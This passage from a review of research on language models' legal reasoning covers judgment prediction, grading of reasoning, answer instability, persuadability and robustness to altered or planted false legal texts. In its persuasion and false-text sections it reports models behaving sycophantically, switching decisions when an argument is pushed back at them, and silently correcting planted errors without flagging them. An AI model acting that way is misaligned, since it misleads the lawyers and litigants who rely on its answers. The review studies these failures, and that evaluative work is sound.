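The lowest score counts, so a good answer to one question can't make up for a bad answer to another. To produce training scores for the third question, Shi and colleagues had a model finish the reasoning several times from the same step and counted how often it reached the court's decision.

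If a step scores below 0.5, the system assigns the error to one of eight types, each with its own remedy. If a legal principle was misapplied, the system retrieves statutes and precedents and rechecks every condition. If the amount of compensation is wrong, it runs a calculation. Other types include ignoring a point in dispute and drawing a conclusion that the facts don't support.

In one example, a woman slipped in a Hong Kong railway station and sued the operator. The system first used the wrong major premise, strict liability, under which the operator would be liable even if it was not at fault. After retrieving the law on occupiers' liability, the system replaced this premise with a duty to take reasonable care. Its reasoning changed accordingly, and it dismissed the claim because the operator had arranged regular cleaning and inspections.

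The table shows how often each system agreed with the court about whether to grant the claim:

| System | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained to predict the judgment directly | 72.4% |
| LegalReasoner without checking and correction | 74.5% |
| LegalReasoner without the list of disputes | 76.0% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 77.2% |
| LegalReasoner | 80.3% |

Writing out the disputes and the steps added about two points, and checking and correcting them added almost six more. Of the eight remedies, removing the one for misapplied legal principles reduced agreement the most, by 3.1 points, while removing the one for compensation reduced it by only about half a point. These results are fairly good evidence that the method improved the legal content and not just the layout. However, only about 65% of the individual items in its judgments matched the court's ruling.

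The cases were also easier than real ones. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 add facts from the court's reasoning to make sure the facts were enough to reach the court's decision. GPT-4 and legal reviewers then looked for descriptions that gave away the result.

The "facts" still contain some of the court's evaluation. In a dispute over the sale of a quota for 330,000 shirts, they include the statement that prices fluctuated too much for later prices to be a guide, which appears in almost the same words in the court's reasoning. A model that receives such facts doesn't have to build the minor premise itself, so an agreement rate of 80% doesn't show how it would perform in a case that no court has decided.

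The study also doesn't show whether stronger models need this help. o1 came within about three points of LegalReasoner without any training on these cases, and Shi and colleagues did not test their verifier on o1's reasoning.

### Supplying doctrine to newer models

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) come closest to separating form from substance in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*. They asked models to decide 13 European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of assembly under Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The models received a short summary of the facts that the Court's registry had prepared before the decision, so the facts did not come from the Court's reasoning.

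There were six conditions:

1. **Facts only.**
2. **Structure.** The model also receives the Court's four stages of analysis and the questions for each. Does Article 11 apply? Did the state interfere with the right? Was the interference justified? What are the consequences?
3. **Passages.** A search adds the most relevant passages from the Court's guide to its Article 11 case law.
4. **Network.** The model receives legal questions, precedents and example situations from a network that links them to the stages of analysis.
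5. **Passages and network**, side by side.
6. **Outline.** GPT-5 combines both into a plan that lists the questions to answer, the relevant precedents and the points likely to be decisive, but leaves the decisions to the model.

The experiment tested seven model versions, counting GPT-5 with low and high reasoning effort as two. The table shows the share of correct outcomes for all seven and for four of them. With 13 cases, each case accounts for 7.7 percentage points.

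| Condition | All seven | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high effort | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 73% | 77% | 85% | 39% | 100% |
| Structure | 75% | 77% | 92% | 39% | 92% |
| Passages | 80% | 100% | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| Network | 87% | 92% | 85% | 69% | 100% |
| Passages and network | 90% | 100% | 77% | 69% | 100% |
| Outline | 96% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% |

Structure on its own made no significant difference to the outcomes or to the quality of the reasons. In their discussion, Engel and colleagues write that all the interventions mattered, but their results contradict this for the four-stage scheme. The models may have already learned the scheme, or their shortcomings may have had another cause.

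Retrieval helped on average, but not for every model. With the passages alone, GPT-5 at high effort got four more cases wrong than with no legal material. The outline brought it to a perfect score, so even a fairly recent model could benefit from legal texts if they came in a usable order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every case right without any legal material, so its score could not improve. Both models are well behind the strongest models of December 2026.

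The Court decided all 13 cases after the training data of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ended, but the other models may have seen some of the decisions in training. Even GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could have found an answer in the retrieved material, because the guide dates from 2025 and may discuss some of the same cases. GPT-5 also wrote the outline for every model, so GPT-4o's perfect score with the outline partly reflects the work of a stronger model that might have known the decisions.

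Models graded the reasons against the Court's own on eight criteria, such as legal accuracy and depth. These grades made up 85% of an overall answer score. The average score out of 100 was 64 with the facts only, 64 with the structure, 68 with the passages, 71 with the network or with both, and 78 with the outline.

The scoring criteria make part of this gain almost automatic. Precise citations and visible sources together account for a quarter of the score, and a model can cite paragraph numbers much more easily when it has the text. The largest improvements were on these two criteria. Citations and sources make an answer easier to check, but they don't show that the model applied the precedents correctly.

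Engel and colleagues also report a composite score, on which the outline has a much larger advantage, but this score appears to contain an error. By their definition, it should equal the answer score in the two conditions without retrieval, yet the published values are only three quarters of the answer score. This exaggerates the benefit of every form of retrieval.

Models that gave good reasons did not reliably reach the correct outcome either. With the passages alone, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest answer score of the seven models, but it agreed with the Court in only six of the 13 cases, the fewest of any model. Some of its other answers may be defensible, since the models saw only a summary of the facts, and Engel and colleagues told the graders not to penalise reasonable disagreement.

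## Comparing model reasoning with the court's own

A model's agreement with a court is easy to measure but is weak evidence of sound reasoning. A program can be right most of the time by always giving the most common answer, as with the French custody rulings. A model may also reproduce a published decision from its training data, or reach the right result for the wrong reason.

Disagreement is also weak evidence of bad reasoning. Weber lost at first instance and won on appeal. If a model argued for repayment because day 40 is later than day 30, the same argument would be wrong according to the first judgment and right according to the second. A court may also use only one of several sufficient grounds. If a list is both late and vague, the court can stop at its lateness, and a model that relies on its vagueness has made no legal mistake. Finally, the court has heard both parties, while a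 model usually gets only a summary of the facts.

Some researchers therefore score a model's reasons separately from its result, as Engel and colleagues did in their 13 assembly cases. They usually compare the model's reasons with the court's, which creates other problems.

### GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, collected 30 judgments that the European Court of Human Rights had published since April 2025. All concern Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The Court examines such complaints in four steps:

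1. Did the state interfere with the applicant's freedom of expression?
2. Did the interference have a basis in law?
3. Did it pursue one of the aims that Article 10 allows, such as preventing crime?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society? This step includes weighing the interference against its aim.

If there was an interference and the answer to any later question is no, the state has violated Article 10.

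GPT-5.4 received the facts and the national law as the Court had summarised them, about 5,000 words per case, and a list of the precedents that the Court had cited. It had to write an assessment of up to 1,000 words and predict whether the Court found a violation. There were three prompts:

- **Plain:** assess the case step by step, with no explanation of what the steps are.
- **Expert:** follow the four steps, as described by a legal expert.
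- **Guide:** work out a procedure from the Court's official guide to Article 10, then apply it.

Three senior law students rated answers for 22 of the cases. They saw the facts, the Court's reasons and two of the three answers side by side. They recorded whether each step was present and rated from 1 to 5 how comprehensive it was compared with the Court's version. They also rated how concise each answer was.

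| Prompt | Steps present | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96% | 3.95 | 3.87 | 82% |
| Expert | 100% | 4.45 | 4.38 | 77% |
| Guide | 99% | 4.22 | 4.10 | 77% |
| Always "violation" | | | | 77% |

The Court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so a program that always predicted a violation would be as accurate as the expert and guide prompts. The plain prompt got one more case right. The expert prompt produced the most highly rated reasoning, but its predictions were no more accurate than those of the other prompts.

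GPT-5.4 usually included the four steps without being told to. With the plain prompt, it most often left out lawfulness, which the students found missing from about 10% of the answers. It never cited a nonexistent paragraph of the facts. It cited 81% to 86% of the paragraphs that it had received and the Court had relied on. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13, so some of this coverage came from citing too much.

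Across the 60 rated answers, comprehensiveness and correct prediction had a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Answers with correct predictions averaged 4.27 for comprehensiveness, compared with 4.20 for those with wrong predictions. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not indicate the quality of reasoning.

That conclusion is plausible, but the correlation only weakly supports it. All the wrong answers come from the same five cases, which all three prompts got wrong, except that the plain prompt got one right. Most ratings were also near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to compare. Even if the 60 answers were independent, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.33. The comparison with always predicting a violation is better evidence, because it shows that GPT-5.4 could have reached its accuracy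 without any legal analysis.

Raina and colleagues also describe the model's analyses as shallow, which seems harsh given average ratings of about 4 out of 5. They base this criticism more on their close reading of individual answers than on the ratings.

### *Tergek v. Türkiye*

The main example is the European Court of Human Rights' *Tergek v. Türkiye* (2025). The applicant was in prison for belonging to a group that Türkiye regards as a terrorist organisation. His sister sent him 31 pages printed from the internet, and his wife later sent him 61. He said the pages contained physiotherapy exercises and material on real-estate management, which he was studying.

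The prison withheld both sets. A judge ruled that withholding the sister's pages was unlawful because nobody had properly assessed their content, and the prisoner received them about a year after they arrived. The Turkish courts upheld the refusal to hand over the wife's pages, reasoning that internet printouts were neither "books" nor "correspondence".

The European Court considered only the wife's letter on its merits. It found no violation, by four votes to three. GPT-5.4 predicted a violation with all three prompts.

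| Step | Majority | GPT-5.4, expert prompt | Three dissenting judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawfulness | Accepted, because the parties did not dispute it | Some formal basis, but probably unlawful | "Serious doubts" |
| Legitimate aim | Yes, security and preventing crime | Plausible | Security concerns can justify restrictions |
| Necessity | Checking all printouts could overwhelm staff, and printouts carry particular security risks | Nobody had examined the content or considered a milder measure | Nobody had carefully weighed a blanket ban against prisoners' rights |
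| Result | No violation | Violation | Violation |

Raina and colleagues criticise the model's vague conclusion on lawfulness. They argue that the Court always reaches a firm conclusion, and that if the interference was unlawful, the model should have found a violation for that reason and stopped. But the dissenting judges, much like the model, expressed doubts about lawfulness and then considered necessity on the assumption that the ban had a legal basis. The instructions in the expert prompt were also to stop only if the interference had no basis in national law, and the model had found some basis.

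On this step the model also lacked the information the majority used. Raina and colleagues acknowledge that it did not receive the parties' submissions and so had no record of their agreement on lawfulness. Six of the ten factual paragraphs that the Court referred to in its reasons came from the Government's submissions.

The model also lacked the information that the Court had excluded the sister's letter. All three answers relied partly on the Turkish judge's ruling on the letter. Raina and colleagues object that the Turkish Constitutional Court overturned this ruling, but the facts do not include a reversal, and the applicant had already received the pages.

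The students gave the model 2 out of 5 for necessity with both the plain and expert prompts. This low mark seems justified, whichever result is correct. The facts included the Constitutional Court's argument that inspecting photocopied documents would place an unreasonable burden on prisons and lower courts. GPT-5.4 reached the same result as the dissenting judges, but none of its three answers discusses this argument, which was the main one on the other side. The dissenting judges accepted that the burden was relevant, then explained why it was not enough.

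The majority's decision was also hard to predict from earlier cases. *Procedural and substantive deference* (Ní Chinnéide, 2025) attributes the result largely to the administrative burden. *Blanket Bans behind Bars* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) calls the judgment a "troubling departure" from the Court's established case law. A lawyer who knew that case law well might have made the same prediction as GPT-5.4.

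The judgment isn't final, either. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Referral of Tergek v. Türkiye to the Grand Chamber* (2025), a panel sent the case to the Grand Chamber, a larger bench of 17 judges, on 15 September 2025. It was still pending in June 2026, according to a copy of the court's *Cases pending before the Grand Chamber*. If the Grand Chamber finds a violation, GPT-5.4's prediction will become correct even though its reasoning hasn't changed.

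The study is also limited to one model and one article of the Convention, and the Court had already selected the facts and precedents. About half of the 30 judgments came out before the model's training data ended on 31 August 2025. *Tergek* is one of them, but the model probably had not memorized that judgment, since it predicted the opposite result.

The published expert prompt also contains a reversed instruction that tells the model to predict a violation if the interference *was* necessary. GPT-5.4 did not follow it in *Tergek*. The guide prompt led to the same wrong predictions as the expert prompt, so the reversal probably had little effect on accuracy.

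### Turning a judgment into a tree of issues

An overall rating may not show which argument a model missed. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides each judgment into issues and scores each issue separately. Its benchmark, LEGIT, contains 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments, 300 of them for testing.

Gemini 2.0 Flash first extracts the facts from the whole judgment and writes a description of the case. It then arranges the issues in a tree, with the claim and the court's order at the top and each issue branching into the smaller issues it depends on. Each issue consists of a party's argument and the court's conclusion about it. A second prompt corrects common errors, and Lee and colleagues corrected the 300 test cases by hand.

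Suppose that in Weber's appeal the court also finds that Lindner's list was itemised. The tree might look like this:

- **Claim:** Lindner must pay Weber 1,200 euros. *Granted.*
  - **Issue 1:** Lindner argues that its list defeats the claim. *Rejected.*
    - **Issue 1.1:** Lindner argues that it posted the list on 25 March. *Rejected, because the postmark says 10 April.*
    - **Issue 1.2:** Lindner argues that the list was itemised. *Accepted.*
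  - **Issue 2:** Lindner argues that Weber appealed too late. *Rejected.*

The model being tested sees the facts and the claim, but not the tree. It can earn up to 10 points. The correct final order is worth 5, and the rest depends on the *N* issues below the claim:

score = 5 (if the order is correct) + 2 × (issues covered / N) + 3 × (issues covered with the right conclusion / N)

Suppose a model orders repayment because the list was not itemised, and never mentions the date or the appeal deadline. It gets 5 points for the order. It also gets 2 × 2/4 = 1 point for covering issues 1 and 1.2, and 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 because only its conclusion on issue 1 is right. The total is 6.75, although the argument fails at its decisive point. An answer that resolved all four issues correctly but ordered the wrong sum would get only 5. The three parts of the score are therefore more informative than the total.

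Lee and colleagues tested 12 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 had the highest average score, 5.71. All 12 are much older than the strongest models of December 2026, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

The error analysis is likely to stay useful for longer. In one case, beneficiaries sued an insurer after a death, under a policy that covered accidents that were sudden, fortuitous and external. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a small model, failed to list these three conditions, which Lee and colleagues call a decomposition error. o3 made a deduction error, meaning it drew the wrong conclusion about an issue. A paramedic's report misled it into attributing the death to choking.

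Models were much more likely to get a larger issue wrong when they covered none of the smaller issues under it or drew a wrong conclusion about any of them. They also covered fewer issues at the deeper levels of the tree, where the detailed questions of fact tend to be.

In LEGIT, unlike in the Article 10 study, good reasoning scores went together with correct outcomes. Two differences probably explain this:

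- **The cases:** Lee and colleagues left out cases in which the judge has discretion over the result, such as claims for pain and suffering. In the remaining cases, the order follows more directly from the issues.
- **The scores:** LEGIT scores whether conclusions are right, and the right conclusion on a major issue often settles the order. The law students rated how comprehensively an answer discussed each step, and an answer can discuss a step at length and still get it wrong.

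Lee and colleagues suggest that better reasoning causes more accurate outcomes. That may well be true, but the correlation between the two can't establish it, because a difficult case would lower both scores.

They also used the scores to train Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Its average score rose from 4.02 to 4.77, compared with 4.31 when training rewarded only the correct order. Rewarding the issues also produced more correct orders than rewarding only the order.

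However, the model covered fewer issues after training, probably because it had learned to avoid doubtful ones. This tradeoff is bad for a lawyer who uses a model to find arguments, since a missing issue is harder to notice than a wrong conclusion.

Giving the untrained model statutes and precedents improved both coverage and correctness, by about 0.4 points in total. A keyword search produced this gain even though it found only about 4% of the sources the courts had cited. Lee and colleagues suspect that seeing any relevant law prompts a model to reason more like a lawyer.

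### Arguing for either side in *CourtReasoner*

In *CourtReasoner*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) took 50 US court opinions and gave each model the facts, a legal question and the side to support. The model then had to write the court's reasoning, with precedents. The study doesn't treat the court's result as the only right answer, because a good lawyer can often make a respectable argument for either side of a contested case.

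Experienced US lawyers and paralegals rated the answers from 0 to 4 on three criteria:

- **Citation relevance:** do the cited cases bear on the question?
- **Constraint extraction:** does the answer identify the conditions that had to hold in the cited case?
- **Argument validity:** do the arguments show that the present facts meet those conditions?

The last two are close to stating the major premise and carrying out the subsumption.

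Most of the systems could search the web, where they might find the original opinion. The instructions therefore prohibited citing it. In some versions, Han and colleagues also deleted a fact from the case, so that a copied argument would no longer fit. One of the systems was OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes a long report. Han and colleagues used it with GPT-4o selected and call it GPT-4o Deep Research. These are its average scores:

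| Criterion | Court's side, all facts | Most important fact deleted | Least important fact deleted | Opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation relevance | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.42 |
| Constraint extraction | 2.96 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 2.17 |
| Argument validity | 3.08 | 2.65 | 2.69 | 2.25 |

Han and colleagues conclude that models struggle when a key fact is missing. But deleting the least important fact lowered scores almost as much as deleting the most important one, so some of the decline must have another cause, such as the changed instructions or chance.

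Arguing for the side opposite the court's seems harder, but the gap is uncertain. Han and colleagues report 50 answers for each side, but their published averages and percentages fit 24 answers for the court's side and 12 for the other. Two of those 12 scored zero on every criterion, probably because they cited no cases, which means an automatic zero under the rubric. Without these two, the averages for the opposite side would be 2.9, 2.6 and 2.7.

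A remaining gap would not necessarily show weak reasoning either. The losing side may have had the worse case, and a model that found the original opinion online would get more help defending the winner.

According to the paper's abstract, more than 60% of outputs from leading models contained invalid arguments. The individual scores are better than this figure suggests, because an answer can lose a point for a minor gap. When GPT-4o Deep Research was given all the facts and argued for the court's side, 21 of its 24 answers scored at least 3 for argument validity.

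Gemini Deep Research did worse, averaging 2.07 to 2.30 on the three criteria when the most important fact was missing. Its answers were nevertheless the longest, at about 5,000 words, compared with 2,600 for GPT-4o Deep Research.

The experts also described the errors in their own words, and GPT-4o sorted their comments into types:

| Error type | Share |
|---|---|
| Factual error | 24% |
| Quotation without a source | 24% |
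| Circular reasoning | 20% |
| Unnecessary analysis | 12% |
| Misquotation | 8% |
| Insufficient analysis | 8% |
| Change to the wrong side | 8% |
| Wrong citation | 4% |

The shares add up to 108%, so some answers presumably had more than one type of error.

Some of the factual errors are small changes of wording. In one case, GPT-4o Deep Research changed an expert witness's figure of 100 percent to "vast majority". In another case, o3 discussed whether a judgment the parties had agreed to was enforceable. The court had no reason to reach that question because the judgment was not open to appeal, so even a correct analysis would be useless to it.

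GPT-4o Deep Research also wrote, correctly but without citing any authority, that gross negligence and wilful or wanton misconduct mean the same thing in South Dakota. The statement would earn credit on a test of legal knowledge, but a judge would need a source before relying on it.

### How well models grade legal reasoning

Because experts are expensive, all three studies also tested models as graders. In the Article 10 study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were given the Court's reasons and rated the answers. Their ratings put the three prompts in the same order as the law students' ratings did, with the expert prompt first and the plain prompt last.

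The model graders were much less reliable on individual answers. Raina and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance but also works for scales. On comprehensiveness, alpha was 0.41 among the model graders and only 0.09 among the students. But the model graders' scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, from 0.16 for Opus 4.7 to 0.33 for GPT-5.5, so the models' agreement may reflect shared scoring habits rather than accuracy. On conciseness, the models agreed no better than the students (alpha of 0.08 against 0.11).

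The students' low alpha makes their disagreement look worse than it was. Their ratings for comprehensiveness were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha discounts agreement expected by chance, which is high when most ratings are near the top of the scale. By a standard formula, the average of three raters with an alpha this low would correlate at only about 0.48 with a perfect grader's scores. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is therefore less bad than it looks, but the students' ratings are too noisy to show how good the model is.

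The students and the model graders also disagreed about where GPT-5.4 was weakest. The students found the biggest shortcomings in the necessity step with all three prompts, but the model graders gave their lowest marks to the legitimate aim step with the plain and expert prompts. The Court weighs the competing interests in the necessity step, so a grader that overlooks problems there would miss some of the most important errors.

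The results from *CourtReasoner* are erratic. Claude 3.7's marks for argument validity correlated at 0.81 with the experts' when GPT-4o Deep Research argued against the court's side, and at zero when it argued for the court's side. The 0.81 figure apparently comes from 12 answers, including the two that scored zero. A grader could do well on such a small set largely by noticing that those two cited no cases.

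Models did best in LEGIT, where they only had to judge whether an answer addressed each issue and whether it reached the court's conclusion on it. Two groups of Korean lawyers graded 44 answers in the same way, covering 300 issues in total, and the alpha for their scores was 0.87. Alpha between the lawyers and the GPT and Gemini graders was 0.62 to 0.74, but for the small Gemma-3-4B it was only 0.20. Half of each score depends on the final order, which is relatively easy to check, so agreement on the individual issues may have been lower.

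The stronger graders' main fault was accepting concepts that were similar to the court's but legally different. For example, if the court held that someone owned a flat, a lenient grader might accept an answer that said the person possessed it.

Lee and colleagues also had the models give each answer a single mark from 0 to 10, with the full judgment for reference. The graders agreed with each other less than when they scored issue by issue, so the scoring format mattered although they had the correct answer. Even with a reference solution, none of the graders that Nagl and colleagues tested on model-written exam answers could replace a human reviewer.

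Narrow questions make grading more consistent, but they also tie the grade more closely to the court's view. Under LEGIT's scoring, the three dissenting judges in *Tergek* would get no points for the result and would lose more points wherever they disagreed with the majority. They would still get credit for covering the administrative burden, because coverage counts even when the conclusion differs. GPT-5.4 never mentioned the burden, so it would not get that credit. Coverage is the fairest part of the score in contested cases because it can reveal a missing argument without requiring the model to reach the majority's conclusion.

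## Whether answers hold under repetition, persuasion and planted errors

The judges in *Tergek* split four to three, so a lawyer could defend either result. But a prisoner would have good reason to complain if the same model found a violation on one run and none on the next. To test for this, researchers keep the legally relevant input fixed, change something that shouldn't matter, and count how often the conclusion changes. One version is counterfactual analysis, which examines what the model's conclusion would have been if one detail had been different. Hu and colleagues describe it as a common way to test fairness and robustness.

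Someone first has to decide which changes should matter. For Weber's appeal, the list might look like this:

| Change | Should the result change? |
|---|---|
| None; ask the same question again | No |
| Present Lindner's argument before Weber's | No |
| Give Weber a different sex or nationality | No, because the deposit rule mentions neither |
| Lindner's lawyer misstates what the first court decided | No, if the court file has the correct version |
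| Weber's lawyer argues that "sends" means delivery | Not for a list posted on 10 April, but possibly for one posted on 30 March |
| Move the postmark from 10 April to 28 March | Yes, if the list is itemised, because it is then on time |

A model that ignored every change would pass the first four tests and be useless as a judge.

The first row is also the baseline for the others. Suppose a model decides for Weber in 90 of 100 runs. If a researcher changes Weber's nationality and gets a different answer once, that may be ordinary variation. If Weber wins only 75 of 100 runs after the change, nationality probably affects the model's decisions.

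### The same question twenty times

For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and to change the names so that models would be less likely to recognise the case. They then asked three other models who should win each case, repeating every question 20 times per model with identical text and the temperature set to zero.

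| Model | Questions on which the answer changed at least once | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

o1 itself changed its answer on 14 of 50 questions (28%), although its temperature was fixed at 1, which makes variation more likely.

A question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest, and many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions were close to that minimum. With a 19-to-1 split, two people asking the same question would get different answers only about 10% of the time. But more than 20 attempts would probably have revealed more unstable questions.

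A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In one case, about a restriction on commercial speech, the result depended on whether the restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers to that question varied between runs. Someone who saw only one of these answers would find a sound argument and no hint that the model might have produced the opposite result.

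Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also report that GPT-4o and Claude agreed with the courts slightly more often than chance. That is doubtful, because the reported margins of error treat all 10,000 answers as independent, although the models were asked the same 500 questions 20 times each. With 500 independent answers, the margin would be about four percentage points either way, and none of the three models would clearly differ from chance, which is understandable on questions that divided the judges.

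The rates describe only hard cases. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) adds that the questions require a model to weigh every issue in a case, not just one point of interpretation. Answers about a simple deadline like Weber's should be steadier, but results on easy tasks can vary too, as the Italian extraction pipeline's did from run to run.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the full test on newer models. The closest is part of *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), in which models decided 15 split appeal cases without being given any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer for the case 97% of the time, GPT-5.1 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92%. The small open model Magistral did so only 71% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because a model that gives its usual answer 97% of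 the time could still give different answers on several of the 15 cases.

### How much the advocate matters

A court has to hear both sides and be open to persuasion, but a party shouldn't win merely because it has the more skilful lawyer. Suttle and Lillis tried to measure how much the choice of lawyer affects the result:

1. They took five split decisions each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland.
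2. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) wrote arguments for both sides of every case.
3. A program repeatedly picked a case at random and gave each side an argument by a different advocate.
4. Twenty set-ups of other or the same models, acting as judges, decided who should win.

Each advocate was equally likely to argue either side, so it should win about half its cases if the judge cares only about the merits. For two advocates who win *m₁* and *m₂* of *n* cases against each other, the judge's persuadability is:

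|*m₁* − *m₂*| / 2*n*

If GPT-5.1 beats GPT-4o in 75 of 100 cases, the score is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when one advocate always wins.

The 20 judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20 when averaged over all pairs of advocates, so the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time. Part of this is noise, because the formula counts a lead in either direction. With about 100 cases per pair, even a judge that nobody could persuade would score about 0.04.

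The next table shows the pair with the largest gap for five of the judges, and three follow-up tests. In one test, the two sides swapped places. In the other two, the judge first decided without arguments and then received only an argument against its own decision, as a new question in one test and as a reply to its earlier answer in the other.

| Judge | Stronger advocate won | Result changed when the order was reversed | Changed after a one-sided argument, fresh question | Changed after the same argument as a reply |
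|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the follow-ups) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano changed most of its decisions when the arguments swapped places, and most one-sided arguments swayed it, so it isn't the most independent judge, although the first column makes it look that way. It probably couldn't distinguish the stronger argument from the weaker one, which also keeps the advocates' win rates close to 50%.

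Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a different weakness. It changed its decision in 11% of cases when the opposing argument came as a fresh question, but in 55% when the same argument came as a reply to its own answer. The difference looks like sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A lawyer who disputes a model's answer in a chat is also replying to the model's own answer.

Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments affects results well beyond ordinary instability. This seems right for Claude, but the evidence for Gemini is weaker than they suggest. They compare the share of reversed results with the share of answers that differ from the model's usual one. But a reversal involves two answers, and either could be the unusual one. If Gemini 3.1 Pro gives its usual answer 92% of the time, two identical runs would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases, so its 11% reversal rate may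 have nothing to do with order. The corresponding range for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 3% to 6%, far below its 18% reversal rate.

A strong advocate may also win because its legal arguments are better, which is not a fault. To test whether better arguments help, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, with only one side having the arguments from the real case. That side won more often in all eight match-ups, but only 51% to 68% of the time, so better legal content seems to help a little.

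Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and both preferred GPT-5.1's overall, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked GPT-4o last. The two graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so there is no firm standard for how persuasive these arguments should have been.

### False legal texts

Models can also rely too much on a document that looks official. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for example by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. A model answered each question from memory, then with the true texts, then with altered texts. The instructions warned that details in the texts might be misleading. Each question had four options, so guessing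 would be right about 25% of the time.

| Model | No text | True texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

When given altered texts, GPT-OSS 120B got many questions wrong that it could answer without any text. Altering only a fifth of the passages lowered the smaller GPT-OSS 20B's score from 88.4% to 35.7%.

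One question concerns catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced the rules for saithe, but herring was still covered by an older one. The altered version adds "UNIFORM" to the title, says the regulation applies to all fishing voyages, and moves the herring provisions elsewhere. A model that reads it carefully will conclude that the new regulation covers both fish.

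The low scores are hard to interpret because the conclusion would arguably be correct if the regulation had really said what the altered text said. The models had no search tool, so they could only compare the text with their memory, and a lawyer would normally want a model to follow the statute rather than its memory. Another model had also designed the alterations to support a wrong answer. The scores are therefore close to worst-case figures and don't show how often models go wrong with ordinary legal databases.

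Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more easily misled by altered texts. Llama 3.1 8B did best with altered texts, but it was also the worst at using true ones, so that result may just reflect poor reading. They also argue that the weakness is worst in law, but with altered texts, four of their seven models scored lower on medical questions than on legal ones.

Still, when a database contains an outdated or incomplete version of the law, a model will often follow that version even if it would have answered correctly without it. Someone therefore has to check the text before giving it to the model.

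### Avoiding an error without checking for it

A false statement should be easier to catch when the same file contains the correct version. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested eight models as judges in 120 US Supreme Court cases. Each model received the facts, the legal question and excerpts from both sides' oral arguments, and had to write a ruling. The researchers planted a false procedural fact in one side's excerpts, usually about what the lower court had decided, and left the rest of the file correct.

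The models repeated the false fact as true in only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). Three of the eight models, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B, produced 81 of the 111. But the rulings seldom pointed out that the lawyer had made a mistake:

| Model | Repeated the error, plain prompt | Named and corrected it, plain prompt | Named and corrected it, prompt with duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2% | 53% | 84% |
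| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2% | 10% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5% | 3% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| All eight models | 3% | 9% | 25% |

The second prompt listed six duties of a judge, including being impartial and assessing arguments by their legal merit and the evidence in the record. The duties raised the share of corrections but left the share of repeated errors at about 3%. The prompt didn't specifically tell the model to look for false statements, so a direct instruction to do so might work better.

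In 86% of the rulings under the plain prompt, the model gave the correct fact and didn't mention the lawyer's version. It may have compared the two versions without reporting the conflict. It may also have copied the fact from the file without detecting the conflict, particularly since its instructions were to begin with the case's procedural history. Or it may have drawn the fact from its training data, because Supreme Court decisions are widely discussed. The models typically opened every file, but that doesn't show that they compared the documents.

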